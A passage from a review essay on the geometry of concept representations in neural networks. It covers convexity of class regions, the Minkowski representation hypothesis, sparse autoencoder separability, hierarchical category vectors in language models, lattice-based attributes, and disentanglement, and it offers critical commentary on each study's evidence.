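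I would treat the 80 per cent score with some caution. A line that leaves its class for the middle third still scores about two thirds, so a region can be far from convex and still score fairly well. The published baselines are for the graph score, so they do not show what Euclidean score to expect by chance. An untrained network would be a useful comparison, since it might also assign nearby activations to the same class.

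The graph score is more informative at the last layer, because the softmax argument does not guarantee a high one. For blood cells it levelled off at 78.4 per cent in the pretrained network and 98.9 per cent in the fine-tuned one, compared with about 12 to 13 per cent for random labels. In the pretrained RoBERTa it hardly changed from layer to layer, and Tětková and colleagues suggest that the topics there form disconnected pieces. Even after fine-tuning, some routes seem to pass through closely related topics.

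These results support approximate convexity, especially in later layers, but they test Gärdenfors's thesis only loosely. The thesis has its best support within single domains such as colour. Classes such as "cat" or "sedentary behaviour" presumably involve several domains, but the tests treat the whole activation space as a single domain.

### Does convexity help learning?

The second prediction was that convex classes are easier to learn. Tětková and colleagues measured each class's convexity before fine-tuning and its recall (the share of its members that the network classifies correctly) after fine-tuning. The correlation with recall was 0.22 ± 0.06 for graph convexity and 0.24 ± 0.06 for Euclidean convexity.

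The preprint describes this as a strong association, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in recall. The correlation also mostly reflects photographs, since a 95 per cent interval this narrow requires nearly a thousand classes and the other four domains have 42 in total.

The correlation also doesn't establish that convexity helps. A class of very similar-looking objects would probably have a compact region in the pretrained network and be easy to recognize later, whether or not convexity helped. Jensen makes a stronger claim, that the model will learn a task better the more convex the regions are. Supporting that claim would require making a class's region more convex without changing the rest of the network, then checking whether fine-tuning works better.

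### Convexity and human similarity judgments

A network could have perfectly convex classes and still arrange them in a way that no human would. For example, apples, lemons, cars and aeroplanes could each occupy a convex region, with apples closer to cars than to lemons. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues therefore asked whether convexity correlates with agreement with human similarity judgments (*Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, 2024).

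They used photographs from the THINGS collection, which covers 1,854 kinds of object, and measured graph convexity for 27 broad categories that people had assigned to these objects. They measured agreement between the network and people with a task in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. The network's choice is the picture left over after pairing the two with the most similar activations. Guessing would match the human choice a third of the time, and people match one another only 67 per cent of the time.

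The study covered three types of vision transformer (ViT, BEiT and data2vec), each in two sizes, before and after fine-tuning. Convexity and agreement rose together through the first half of the networks. Agreement peaked around the middle and then fell. In the pretrained networks, convexity also levelled off or fell, so the correlation stayed mostly positive. In the fine-tuned networks, convexity kept rising while agreement fell, which made the correlation strongly negative in the late layers.

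Dorszewski and colleagues tested whether making the activations match human choices better also raises convexity. They trained an affine transformation of the activations to improve the match, then measured convexity again. Separately, they compared both measures before and after fine-tuning. The table shows the results for the last layer, with changes in percentage points.

| Network | Convexity at start | Agreement at start | Transformation: agreement | Transformation: convexity | Fine-tuning: convexity | Fine-tuning: agreement |
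|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT base | 56.5% | 34.7% | +15.4 | +1.7 | +16.0 | +6.6 |
| ViT large | 58.7% | 34.5% | +13.8 | −1.3 | +9.6 | +10.0 |
| BEiT base | 20.5% | 37.0% | +13.1 | +5.0 | +44.3 | +1.3 |
| BEiT large | 20.2% | 37.0% | +12.4 | +4.0 | +51.5 | −0.7 |
| data2vec base | 40.2% | 41.2% | +13.6 | +3.6 | +26.1 | −7.4 |
| data2vec large | 57.7% | 41.8% | +13.6 | +5.7 | +14.1 | −6.4 |

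In the pretrained networks, raising agreement by about 14 points raised convexity by about 3 points on average, though convexity fell in one network. Applying the same method to the fine-tuned networks improved agreement by 13 points, but convexity mostly fell slightly. The small gains in the pretrained networks also depend on using the graph score, because an invertible affine transformation can change which pictures are neighbours but cannot alter Euclidean convexity.

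There was no consistent effect in the other direction, from convexity to agreement with people. Fine-tuning more than tripled the convexity of the large BEiT but left its agreement with people almost unchanged. In both sizes of data2vec, convexity rose and agreement fell. Fine-tuning changes much else besides convexity, so these results don't isolate the effect of convexity. They do show that human categories can become far more convex in a network without being arranged any more as people arrange them. Sorting pictures into classes requires keeping the classes apart, but which classes are next to each other may make no difference to the sorting.

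### Activations as sums of convex regions

The work described so far treats each concept as a region of the whole activation space. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Into the Rabbit Hull* that an activation is instead a sum of several points, each from its own convex region. They study DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled images. It cuts an image into small square patches and treats each patch as a token.

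Fel and colleagues began with the linear representation hypothesis and trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2's activations, with a dictionary of 32,000 directions, eight of which could be active for any token. In its usual form, the hypothesis predicts that the directions will be nearly orthogonal and that each will rarely be active. But many of the directions were similar to one another, and some came in opposite pairs, such as those for white and black shirts. Three were active throughout the data set and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. The tokens within one image also formed a smooth, connected, low-dimensional set, even after the researchers removed the position information.

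Their alternative is the Minkowski representation hypothesis. The Minkowski sum of two regions is the set of all points that one can get by adding a point of one region to a point of the other. Each region in the hypothesis has a set of corner points called archetypes and contains all their weighted averages. An activation x then has the form

$$x=\sum_{i\in S}\sum_j z_{ij}\,a_{ij},\qquad z_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j z_{ij}=1\ \text{for each } i,$$

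where $a_{ij}$ is archetype j of region i, $z_{ij}$ is its weight, and S is the small set of regions that this activation uses. A patch showing a rabbit might combine a point from a region for kinds of animal with a point from a region for depth and one from a region for position in the image.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the region for animals has the archetypes cat (0, 0) and rabbit (4, 0), and the region for depth has the archetypes foreground (0, 1) and background (0, 3). A patch three quarters of the way from cat to rabbit and halfway from foreground to background has the activation (3, 0) + (0, 2) = (3, 2). The possible sums fill a rectangle with corners at (0, 1), (4, 1), (0, 3) and (4, 3).

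The design of transformers gives a reason to expect such sums. Each attention head turns every token into a "value" vector. For a given token, the head takes an average of these vectors, weighted by a softmax. Because softmax weights are positive and sum to 1, the result lies in the convex hull of the value vectors. A layer applies a linear transformation to the output of each of its several heads and adds the results, so the total is always a point in a Minkowski sum of convex regions.

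The hypothesis goes further than this theorem. The corners in the theorem are the value vectors of one image, so they change with every image, whereas an archetype such as "rabbit" should stay the same. The theorem also covers only the output of attention, but the residual stream contains other contributions, including those of the nonlinear layers between the attention layers.

Fel and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence from ImageNet pictures, and they call them compatible with the hypothesis rather than proof of it:

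- Straight lines between two tokens quickly moved away from all real activations, whereas routes through neighbouring tokens stayed close to them.
- Weighted averages of about 10 archetypes per image reconstructed the tokens with less error than the sparse autoencoder did.
- When the researchers grouped the archetypes by how often they occurred together, they fell into distinct blocks, as one would expect if each block were a separate region.

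The result about straight lines is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the hypothesis. A Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. The result is still consistent with the hypothesis if different tokens use different sets of regions, which the hypothesis allows, or if the activations fill only part of the sum. It also raises the possibility that the Euclidean convexity score tests networks on activations they would never produce. The comparison with the autoencoder seems to give the archetypes an advantage, because each image gets its own set of archetypes, which has to describe only about 260 tokens, while the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images. None of the three tests changes an activation to see whether DINOv2 uses the proposed regions.

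If the hypothesis is correct, a concept is a corner or a part of a region, and moving along a direction is meaningful only up to a limit. In the rectangle above, adding (1, 0) to the patch at (3, 2) turns it fully into a rabbit. Adding (5, 0) moves it to (8, 2), outside the region the network produces. When experimenters steer a model by pushing its activations along a direction, the effect sometimes levels off or reverses if they push too far. Fel and colleagues suggest that this may be because the activations overshoot an archetype, and they recommend moving towards the archetype and stopping there. Directions still work well inside the rectangle, where the first coordinate measures exactly how rabbit-like a patch is, so the hypothesis is mainly a reason not to extrapolate beyond it.

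It also makes concepts harder to recover, because one usually cannot work out the separate regions from their sum. The rectangle could equally be a single region with four archetypes, and a regular hexagon is both a sum of three line segments and a sum of two triangles. A sparse autoencoder trained on only one layer's activations is therefore not guaranteed to find the right parts. Fel and colleagues think attention weights and the activations of earlier layers might supply the missing information.

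### When one neuron can separate a concept

Sparse autoencoders also face a geometric limit. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which concepts an autoencoder's neurons can pick out. They treat a concept as a set of activations. A single neuron separates the concept if it is active on every activation in that set and on no others in the data.

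In the type of autoencoder they analyse, a neuron computes w · x + b and is active when the result is positive. It is therefore active on one side of a flat boundary. The convex hull of a set, written Conv, is the smallest convex region that contains it. If every point of C is on the active side, so is the whole of Conv(C), and if every point of D is on the inactive side, so is the whole of Conv(D). Zhang and colleagues prove that one neuron can separate C exactly when the two hulls do not meet:

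$$\operatorname{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{\operatorname{Conv}(D)}=\varnothing.$$

Several neurons together can separate a concept that a single neuron cannot, if an input counts as belonging to the concept only when all of them are active. Each neuron can then exclude a different part of D, the set of activations for inputs outside the concept. If C is the set of activations for inputs in the concept, the condition becomes $\operatorname{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{D}=\varnothing$, where the bar means that the boundary of D is included. The convex hull of C then has to avoid only D and its boundary, not the convex hull of D.

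A child category is hard to separate from the rest of its parent when its members lie inside the convex hull of the parent's other members. Suppose robins occupy the points (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in a two-dimensional space, and hawks, ducks, owls and penguins occupy (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). The convex hull of the other birds is a diamond that contains the robins, so no single neuron can be active for all the robins and none of the other birds. Two neurons can separate the robins if one is active where the coordinates sum to less than 2 and the other where they sum to more than −2, because both are active only for the robins. But no set of neurons, however large, can be active together for all the other birds and not for the robins, because any convex region that contains the other birds also contains the robins.

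Typicality may make the problem worse. Balkenius and Gärdenfors point out that some positions in a convex region are more central than others, and prototype theory suggests that typical members would be found there. A typical child category such as robins would then be surrounded by other kinds of bird, while penguins, near the edge, might need only one neuron.

Even several neurons cannot exactly separate a child category from the rest of its parent if other members of the parent lie inside the child's hull, or if the child touches the rest of the parent. On a line, for example, no set of neurons exactly separates the stretch from 0 to 1 from the rest of a parent that runs from 0 to 2. This failure is minor, because a neuron can still classify every point correctly except the one at the border. In general, a group of these neurons can approximate a concept arbitrarily closely only if the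 concept is convex, apart from differences too small to affect the chosen measure of error.

The theorems concern neurons that could exist, but training may not find them. Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, for ten classes of photographs. The tench, a kind of fish, was the easiest class to separate with a flat boundary, but the best single neuron in one autoencoder had an F1 score of only 0.446, and a combination of five reached 0.768. Across these ten classes and five classes of restaurant and business reviews, combinations of neurons gave the best score for 13 of the 15 concepts in autoencoders of this type. Zhang and colleagues also tested Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the neurons with the largest activations for each input, so a neuron's region need not be convex. When both types were compared, a single Top-K neuron gave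 the best score for 12 of the 15 concepts. Such a neuron can benefit from the extra boundaries created by competition with other neurons.

They also examined 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters, using categories that are nested by definition, such as words that begin with "st" within words that begin with "s". For each prefix, they took the neuron with the smallest set of active inputs that covered at least 70 per cent of the words with that prefix. The longer prefix's set was properly inside the shorter prefix's set in only 0.8 per cent of 58,104 nested pairs. The two sets merged in 39 per cent of pairs and were not nested at all in 29 per cent.

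In one of these autoencoders, the neuron for "s" missed 682 words that begin with the letter, and 306 of them activated a neuron for the fragment "st" instead. The "st" neuron also fired on the fragment "estanding", so neither neuron matched its category exactly. Interpretability researchers call the first problem feature absorption. The usual explanation is that training penalizes every additional active neuron, so the penalty is lower if the parent neuron (here "s") stays inactive when a child neuron (here "st") is active. The theorems do not strictly apply to this autoencoder because it is of the Top-K type.

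## How language models encode category hierarchies and defining attributes

Categories are nested, so every robin is a bird and every bird is an animal. The autoencoder neurons that Zhang and colleagues examined rarely reproduced this nesting, but the autoencoders may be responsible rather than the language model. Other researchers have looked for the hierarchy in the vectors that a language model uses to choose its next word. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe, Victor Veitch and others at the University of Chicago proposed that each step down the hierarchy is a vector at right angles to the vector for the category above. Bo Xiong at Stanford University proposed that a category is a region whose boundaries are the category's attributes.

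### The linear representation hypothesis made exact

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) points out that researchers have meant at least three things by saying that a network represents a concept linearly. They may mean that the vector differences within pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" are all parallel, that a linear probe can read the concept from an activation, or that adding a vector to an activation can change that concept and no other.

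To connect the three, Park and colleagues look only at the last step of the computation. The final layer turns a text x into an activation λ(x), and the model also has a fixed vector γ(y), called an unembedding vector, for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability of each next token depends on the inner product of the two:

$$P(y\mid x)\;\propto\; e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}.$$

A concept here is anything that can vary while everything else stays the same, such as the sex of the person a word refers to. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Sex and language are separable, because English has "king" and "queen" and French has "roi" and "reine". A direction $\gamma_W$ represents the concept W if, for every pair of words that differ only in W, the difference between their vectors is a positive multiple of $\gamma_W$.

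The log odds of "queen" against "king" are λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), which is a positive multiple of λ(x) · $\gamma_W$. The direction $\gamma_W$ that word pairs share is therefore also a linear probe on the activation λ(x).

Steering an attribute needs a different vector from the one that measures it. Suppose the direction for sex is (1, 0) and the direction for language is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the log odds of "queen" over "king", but it also raises the log odds of the French "roi" over "king", because (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1. Adding (1, −1) changes only the sex, because its inner product is 1 with the sex direction and 0 with the language direction.

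### Why ordinary angles are not enough

The two concepts in this example are 45 degrees apart, but that angle means little. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the transposed inverse of A preserves the inner products between unembedding vectors and activations, so the model's output probabilities stay the same. One choice of A keeps (1, 0) fixed and moves (1, 1) to (0, 1), which puts the concepts 90 degrees apart. Training adjusts the vectors only through the probabilities, so the training objective does not favour one set of angles over another.

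Park and colleagues therefore choose the angles with a causal inner product, which makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. In the transformed example, the steering vector (1, −1) has become (1, 0), the same as the probe direction. They prove that a causal inner product makes steering vectors and probe directions match in general, given enough separable concepts.

To find such an inner product, they assume that if one draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept says nothing about its value on a separable one. Learning that a random word is French, for example, hardly helps in guessing whether it refers to a man. This leads to a family of inner products, from which they pick the simplest:

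$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^{\top}\operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}v,$$

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Using it amounts to whitening, a transformation that stretches and squeezes the space until the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction.

Experiments tested the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts that included verb forms, pairs of languages and male⇒female. For all except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between matched words aligned with a shared direction much more than the differences between random words did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, though related ones, such as the verb forms, were not. A French⇒Spanish direction computed from single words also separated French passages of Wikipedia from Spanish ones. When the experimenters added enough of the male⇒female vector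 to the activation for "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most probable next word.

### Categories as corners and hierarchies as right angles

"Animal" has no natural opposite as "male" does, so it has no matched pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition to such categories. Adding the animal vector to an activation must make animal words more probable without changing the odds of a mammal word against a bird word, or of one mammal word against another. Otherwise the vector would also represent a narrower concept than "animal".

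Adding the animal vector ℓ changes the log odds of "dog" against "sparrow" by ℓ · (g(dog) − g(sparrow)), where g is the whitened unembedding vector. This change must be zero for every pair of animals, so all animal words must have the same inner product with ℓ. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have an inner product of zero. In the ideal case, a penguin therefore counts as an animal just as much as a dog does, as in the classical theory, and the animal vector does not encode typicality. Park and colleagues expect the inner products in real models to scatter around these values.

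The shared value also gives the vector a length, which a mere direction lacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every animal word has 4 as its first coordinate and every other word has 0. The animal vector is then (4, 0, 0), and adding it to an activation raises the score of every animal word by 16. Let the vector for mammals be (4, 3, 0) and the vector for birds (4, 0, 3). The step from animal to mammal is (0, 3, 0), and the step from mammal to bird is (0, −3, 3). Both are orthogonal to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that this holds whenever such vectors exist:

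$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\perp(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}),\qquad \ell_{\text{animal}}\perp(\ell_{\text{bird}}-\ell_{\text{mammal}}).$$

Successive steps down the hierarchy, such as organism to animal and animal to mammal, are also orthogonal to each other. The category vectors themselves overlap. In the example, the cosine between the animal and mammal vectors is 0.8 because the mammal vector contains the whole animal vector. Park and colleagues suggest that this overlap is one reason sparse autoencoders may handle hierarchies poorly, and that a dictionary of steps would be easier to separate than a dictionary of categories.

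A set of exclusive categories, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, forms a polytope, the convex hull of the four category vectors. In the ideal case it is a simplex, a figure like a triangle or tetrahedron in which each corner after the first adds a dimension. According to the poster *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), this holds if, for any set of probabilities over the categories, some context makes the model assign them. This use of convexity differs from Gärdenfors's because the corners are whole categories, not individual animals.

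### Results in Gemma

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind, with "dog" under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal". They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma-2B. For each category, they used 70 per cent of the words to find a direction along which those words have nearly the same value, well away from zero. They then measured the remaining 30 per cent along that direction, on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0 under the theory. The held-out nouns averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members also fell to about 0. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same.

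They also computed what happens to the log odds between pairs of words when one adds the vector for a contrast between two categories.

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Contrast lower in the hierarchy | Change in the lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

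The first row means that, on average, the odds of an animal word against a plant word rise about 170-fold, while the odds of a reptile against a mammal hardly change. The vector can still change the odds between individual animal words, since a standard deviation of 1.22 corresponds to a factor of about 3.4 in either direction. The fitting procedure also favors directions along which all animal words have similar projections, which helps keep the reptile-mammal contrast small. Only the softmax follows the final layer, so the changes are the same for every context. They follow from the unembedding vectors alone and give no information about how the model reached its activation.

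### Random categories are orthogonal too

The prediction about right angles is harder to test, because two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues focus on this problem in their critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. Whitening brings the vocabulary vectors even closer to right angles with each other.

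They ran the original code on three kinds of material for which it should have failed:

- With a list of emotions, words for joy came out roughly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.
- Five nonsense categories, each made of about a hundred unrelated objects, showed the same right angles and also formed simplices.
- Animal categories formed similar polytopes when random numbers replaced Gemma's trained unembedding vectors.

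Golechha and colleagues explain the result with a model that has six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions, so whitening makes all the token vectors exactly orthogonal. Tokens a, b and c are called "bleggs", and a alone is called a "lant". If each token vector has length 1, the vector for bleggs is (a + b + c)/3. Its inner products with a and with itself are both 1/3, so it is orthogonal to the difference between the lant and blegg vectors. The published example uses the sum a + b + c, which breaks this orthogonality, but the average has the length that the definition requires. Even though the hierarchy is invented, the orthogonality holds because the tokens in the narrow category are a subset of those in the broad one.

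Park's group replied to the critics that some contexts should make both joyful and sad words more likely, so joy and sadness need not be opposites under the group's definition. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't resolve the critics' practical worry that one cannot steer a model away from sadness by steering it towards joy.

One of two further controls in the final version of the 2024 paper replaces each category's true parent with a random category, which moves the cosine far from zero. This result provides only weak evidence. The difference between two orthogonal vectors of equal length has a cosine of −0.71 with the vector subtracted, so unrelated categories would give a strongly negative value in any high-dimensional space.

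In a second, better control, Park and colleagues again shuffled the vectors among the words. When they used all the words in each category, the right angles remained, as expected from the blegg example. They then drew a separate 70 per cent sample for each category, so the mammal sample was no longer a subset of the animal sample. The cosine fell to about −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed close to zero with the real ones. The animal vector evidently captures something that animal words outside the sample share.

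The critique shows that polytopes arise almost automatically in a space this large, so the pictures of right angles and simplices lose most of their value as evidence. But it does not explain the results on held-out words. The vectors of seventy arbitrary objects would not identify the other thirty members of a nonsense category, and the shuffled baseline confirms this. The Gemma experiments establish that the words in most WordNet categories share a linear component in the model's final vocabulary space.

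### Attributes that are not independent

Both the theory and the critique concern whitened vectors at the last layer. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) instead used ordinary cosines at middle layers, layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. They built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, each from ten pairs of antonyms, and measured the positions of 360 words along them. On every axis, the positions correlated with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from just above 0.3 to over 0.8.

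This supports the view that attributes lie along directions, but the 32 axes were far from orthogonal. Their first three principal components accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variance in the small model and more than 33 per cent in the large one, compared with the 9.4 per cent expected if the axes were orthogonal. The cosine between two axes also predicted how strongly people's ratings on the two scales correlated.

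Kozlowski and Boutyline then tested whether the overlap affects the model's answers. They added one axis to a word's activations, for instance pushing "piano" towards beautiful, and asked the model whether it associated the word more with "soft" or "hard". Answers on other scales shifted in proportion to the cosine between each scale's axis and the added one. These shifts were smaller in the 70B model, but so was the shift on the intended scale.

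A thing can be both beautiful and hard, so beauty and softness are causally separable, and a vector that changes both is not a linear representation of beauty in Park's sense. A different vector might change beauty alone, so this result doesn't refute the theory. The change in softness could also arise later in the network, if the model infers from a piano's beauty that its sound is soft. Still, the result means that an axis made from antonyms, the usual method, should not be expected to represent only one attribute.

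### A category as a list of attributes

Park's method defines "bird" by a list of bird words, without identifying what birds have in common. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) starts from attributes instead. It uses formal concept analysis, a mathematical method that needs only a table of which objects have which attributes.

| | Feathers | Lays eggs | Flies | Eats fish |
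|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Penguin | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ostrich | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bat | no | no | yes | no |

A formal concept pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes. It includes every object that has all of those attributes and every attribute that all of those objects share. For example, the sparrow, penguin and ostrich form a concept with feathers and egg-laying. The sparrow and penguin alone do not form a concept, because the ostrich also has every attribute they share.

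A concept with more attributes covers fewer objects, so the concepts can be ordered from general to specific. The meet of two concepts is the most general concept that falls under both. We find it by combining their attributes. For example, the meet of "bird" and "flying thing" is "flying bird", which in this table includes only the sparrow. The join is the most specific concept that covers both, so it keeps only the attributes they share. The sparrow and the penguin both have feathers and lay eggs, so their join also includes the ostrich. A set of concepts in which every pair has a meet and a join is called a lattice.

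Xiong turns each column of the table into geometry. Attribute m has a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$, and an object with vector v has the attribute when

$$v\cdot d_m\ge\tau_m.$$

The points that satisfy an attribute's threshold condition fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the overlap of its attributes' half-spaces and is therefore convex. For example, let the first axis of a plane measure feathers, with a threshold of 2, and the second measure flying, with a threshold of 3. If the sparrow is at (5, 6), the penguin at (4, 1), the ostrich at (3, 2) and the bat at (1, 7), the feathered region contains the sparrow, penguin and ostrich, and the flying region contains the sparrow and bat. Only the sparrow is in both. Dropping a condition enlarges the region, so moving up the hierarchy means removing boundaries. If the attribute directions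 are linearly independent, shifting the origin, here to (2, 3), can make every threshold zero.

Xiong proves that thresholded directions always yield a complete lattice. The theorem is correct, but the lattice, like the polytopes, follows automatically, because any table of yes/no values produces one, even a table filled in at random. The hypothesis about language models depends on whether the half-spaces reproduce the true table and whether the resulting order matches a known hierarchy, both of which must be tested empirically.

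### Recovering the table and the hierarchy

For the test, Xiong took five domains from WordNet and had GPT-4o list attributes for each and fill in the table. Each object's vector is the average of the final-layer activations for its names. Xiong computed the directions from a training set, using a method similar to Park's, and set each threshold halfway between the average positions of objects with and without the attribute. The table below gives F1 scores in per cent for LLaMA 3.1 8B, with scores in brackets for a simpler baseline that uses only average vectors.

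| Domain | Objects | Attributes | Recovering attributes | Recovering the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5 (63.7) | 77.1 (66.7) |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4 (63.3) | 70.4 (63.8) |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1 (68.1) | 75.4 (55.7) |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5 (63.9) | 68.3 (59.1) |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0 (68.4) | 69.6 (56.8) |

A random baseline scored between 45 and 50 on the attributes. Gemma-7B gave similar results and Mistral-7B somewhat lower ones. Mistral's hierarchy score for plants was 57.1, below its own baseline of 60.5. Among LLaMA-3 models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, size helped little with animals, plants and food but much more with events and cognition.

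The hierarchy scores do not come from strict half-spaces. Xiong gives each concept a profile $\pi$, a list of its positions along all the attribute directions, scaled to length 1. The degree to which A falls under B is

$$\frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\,\sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))},\qquad \phi(t)=\log(1+e^t),$$

where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The attributes that are strong in B count most, and the score is high if they are also strong in A. With feathers and flying as the only attributes, let "bird" have the profile (1, 0) and "sparrow" the profile (0.71, 0.71). The score for sparrow under bird is 0.67, and for bird under sparrow it is 0.62. The order is right, but the margin is narrow.

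The evidence for meets and joins is weaker. Xiong's method ranked the correct WordNet answer higher than the baselines did on samples of 200 pairs per domain. Its highest-ranked joins for dog and wolf are sensible and include "predator", "animal" and "canine". But its meets for the same pair are "dog", "hound" and "puppy", and its meets for horse and zebra include "pony" and "stallion". No pony is a zebra, so these look like near neighbours of one of the two words rather than an intersection. This may be partly due to the formula. A meet should have every attribute that either concept has, but Xiong computes the meet's profile by taking the smaller of the two values for each attribute, which keeps only the attributes they share.

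### Defining or merely typical

In the strict version of the method, a formal concept is a classical definition relative to its table, because every member of the concept has all of its attributes and no other object in the table has them all. For example, if the table lists a penguin as a bird that doesn't fly, flying can't be part of the definition of a bird.

The experiments are less strict. Xiong asked GPT-4o for salient attributes that help classify things, and the example for birds is flying, feathers and egg-laying, although not all birds fly. The profile of "bird" also comes from the activations for the word itself, so its value for flying can be high no matter how many flightless birds the table contains. An inclusion score built on such profiles measures resemblance to what people usually say about birds, which is closer to a prototype than a definition.

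Correlated attributes are also hard to tell apart. In the small table, the columns for feathers and egg-laying are identical, so no method could learn a different direction for each. A larger table separates those two, but among living animals, all birds and only birds have feathers. A direction that distinguishes feathered animals may therefore be a direction for birds, in which case the category did not come from the attribute.

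An intervention could help distinguish these cases. One could move the activation for "eagle" below the threshold for flying, then separately below the threshold for feathers, and ask the model each time whether an eagle is a bird. If the model uses feathers as a defining attribute, only the change to feathers should alter the answer. Xiong proposes steering along several attributes at once as an application of the lattice, but the published evidence consists of classification and ranking. We therefore don't yet know whether any of these models uses an animal's attributes to determine whether it is a bird.

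## Networks trained on data whose dimensions are known

Nobody knows which dimensions a language model's activations should have, so a researcher who finds separate directions for feathers and flying has no correct answer to compare them with. Some researchers avoid this problem by generating data from a few known dimensions and training small networks on it. They can then check whether a network separates those dimensions, and under what conditions.

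### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Machine learning researchers call a representation disentangled if a change in one underlying factor of the data, such as the size of an object, changes only one factor of the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that a network cannot in general learn such a representation from unlabelled images alone, although many researchers had hoped it could. A method can succeed only if both the model and the data have some bias towards the right factors.

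Suppose a program draws circles. For each circle it picks two independent numbers from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, $z_1$ for size and $z_2$ for brightness, with 0 as the average. The probability density of a pair is

$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}.$$

The density depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of points is round and looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

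$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and normally distributed. A second program could pick $u_1$ and $u_2$ at random, convert them back to a size and a brightness, and draw the circle. It would produce every picture exactly as often as the first program, but its basic dimensions are different. Raising $u_1$ makes a circle larger and brighter, and raising $u_2$ makes it smaller and brighter. No collection of unlabelled pictures, however large, can show which program drew them. A network that separates size from brightness is disentangled with respect to the first program and entangled with respect to the second.

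The theorem generalizes this example to any two or more independent dimensions. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but almost everywhere a change in any one coordinate of z changes every coordinate of f(z). This holds even if the distribution isn't round. If the points fill a square evenly, for instance, one can transform each coordinate to have a Gaussian distribution, rotate the points, and then reverse the transformation.

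The theorem concerns arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that favours one solution. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that some models may therefore converge to the true dimensions in practice.

To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders (VAEs) on seven sets of simple images, such as shapes and toy cars. A VAE's encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, each represented by a mean and a variance, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. The study compared six methods that use a penalty to encourage the numbers to be independent of one another. Each method was tested at six penalty strengths, with 50 random starting points per strength. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in how disentangled a network was.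 Method and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random starting point.

Good runs therefore existed, but finding them required labels, because measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify them. Settings that had worked on one data set beat or equalled a randomly chosen network on another only 59 per cent of the time, even when the measure of disentanglement stayed the same. Locatello and colleagues also found no evidence that more disentangled networks needed fewer examples to learn a later task.

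### Two ways to track several hidden processes

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied sequences, which language models learn from, rather than images. Most of the team work at Simplex, a research group at the Astera Institute. Their data come from several hidden processes that run side by side. At every step, each process emits a symbol, called a "sub-token". The researchers merge each step's sub-tokens into a single token, and the network receives only the merged tokens.

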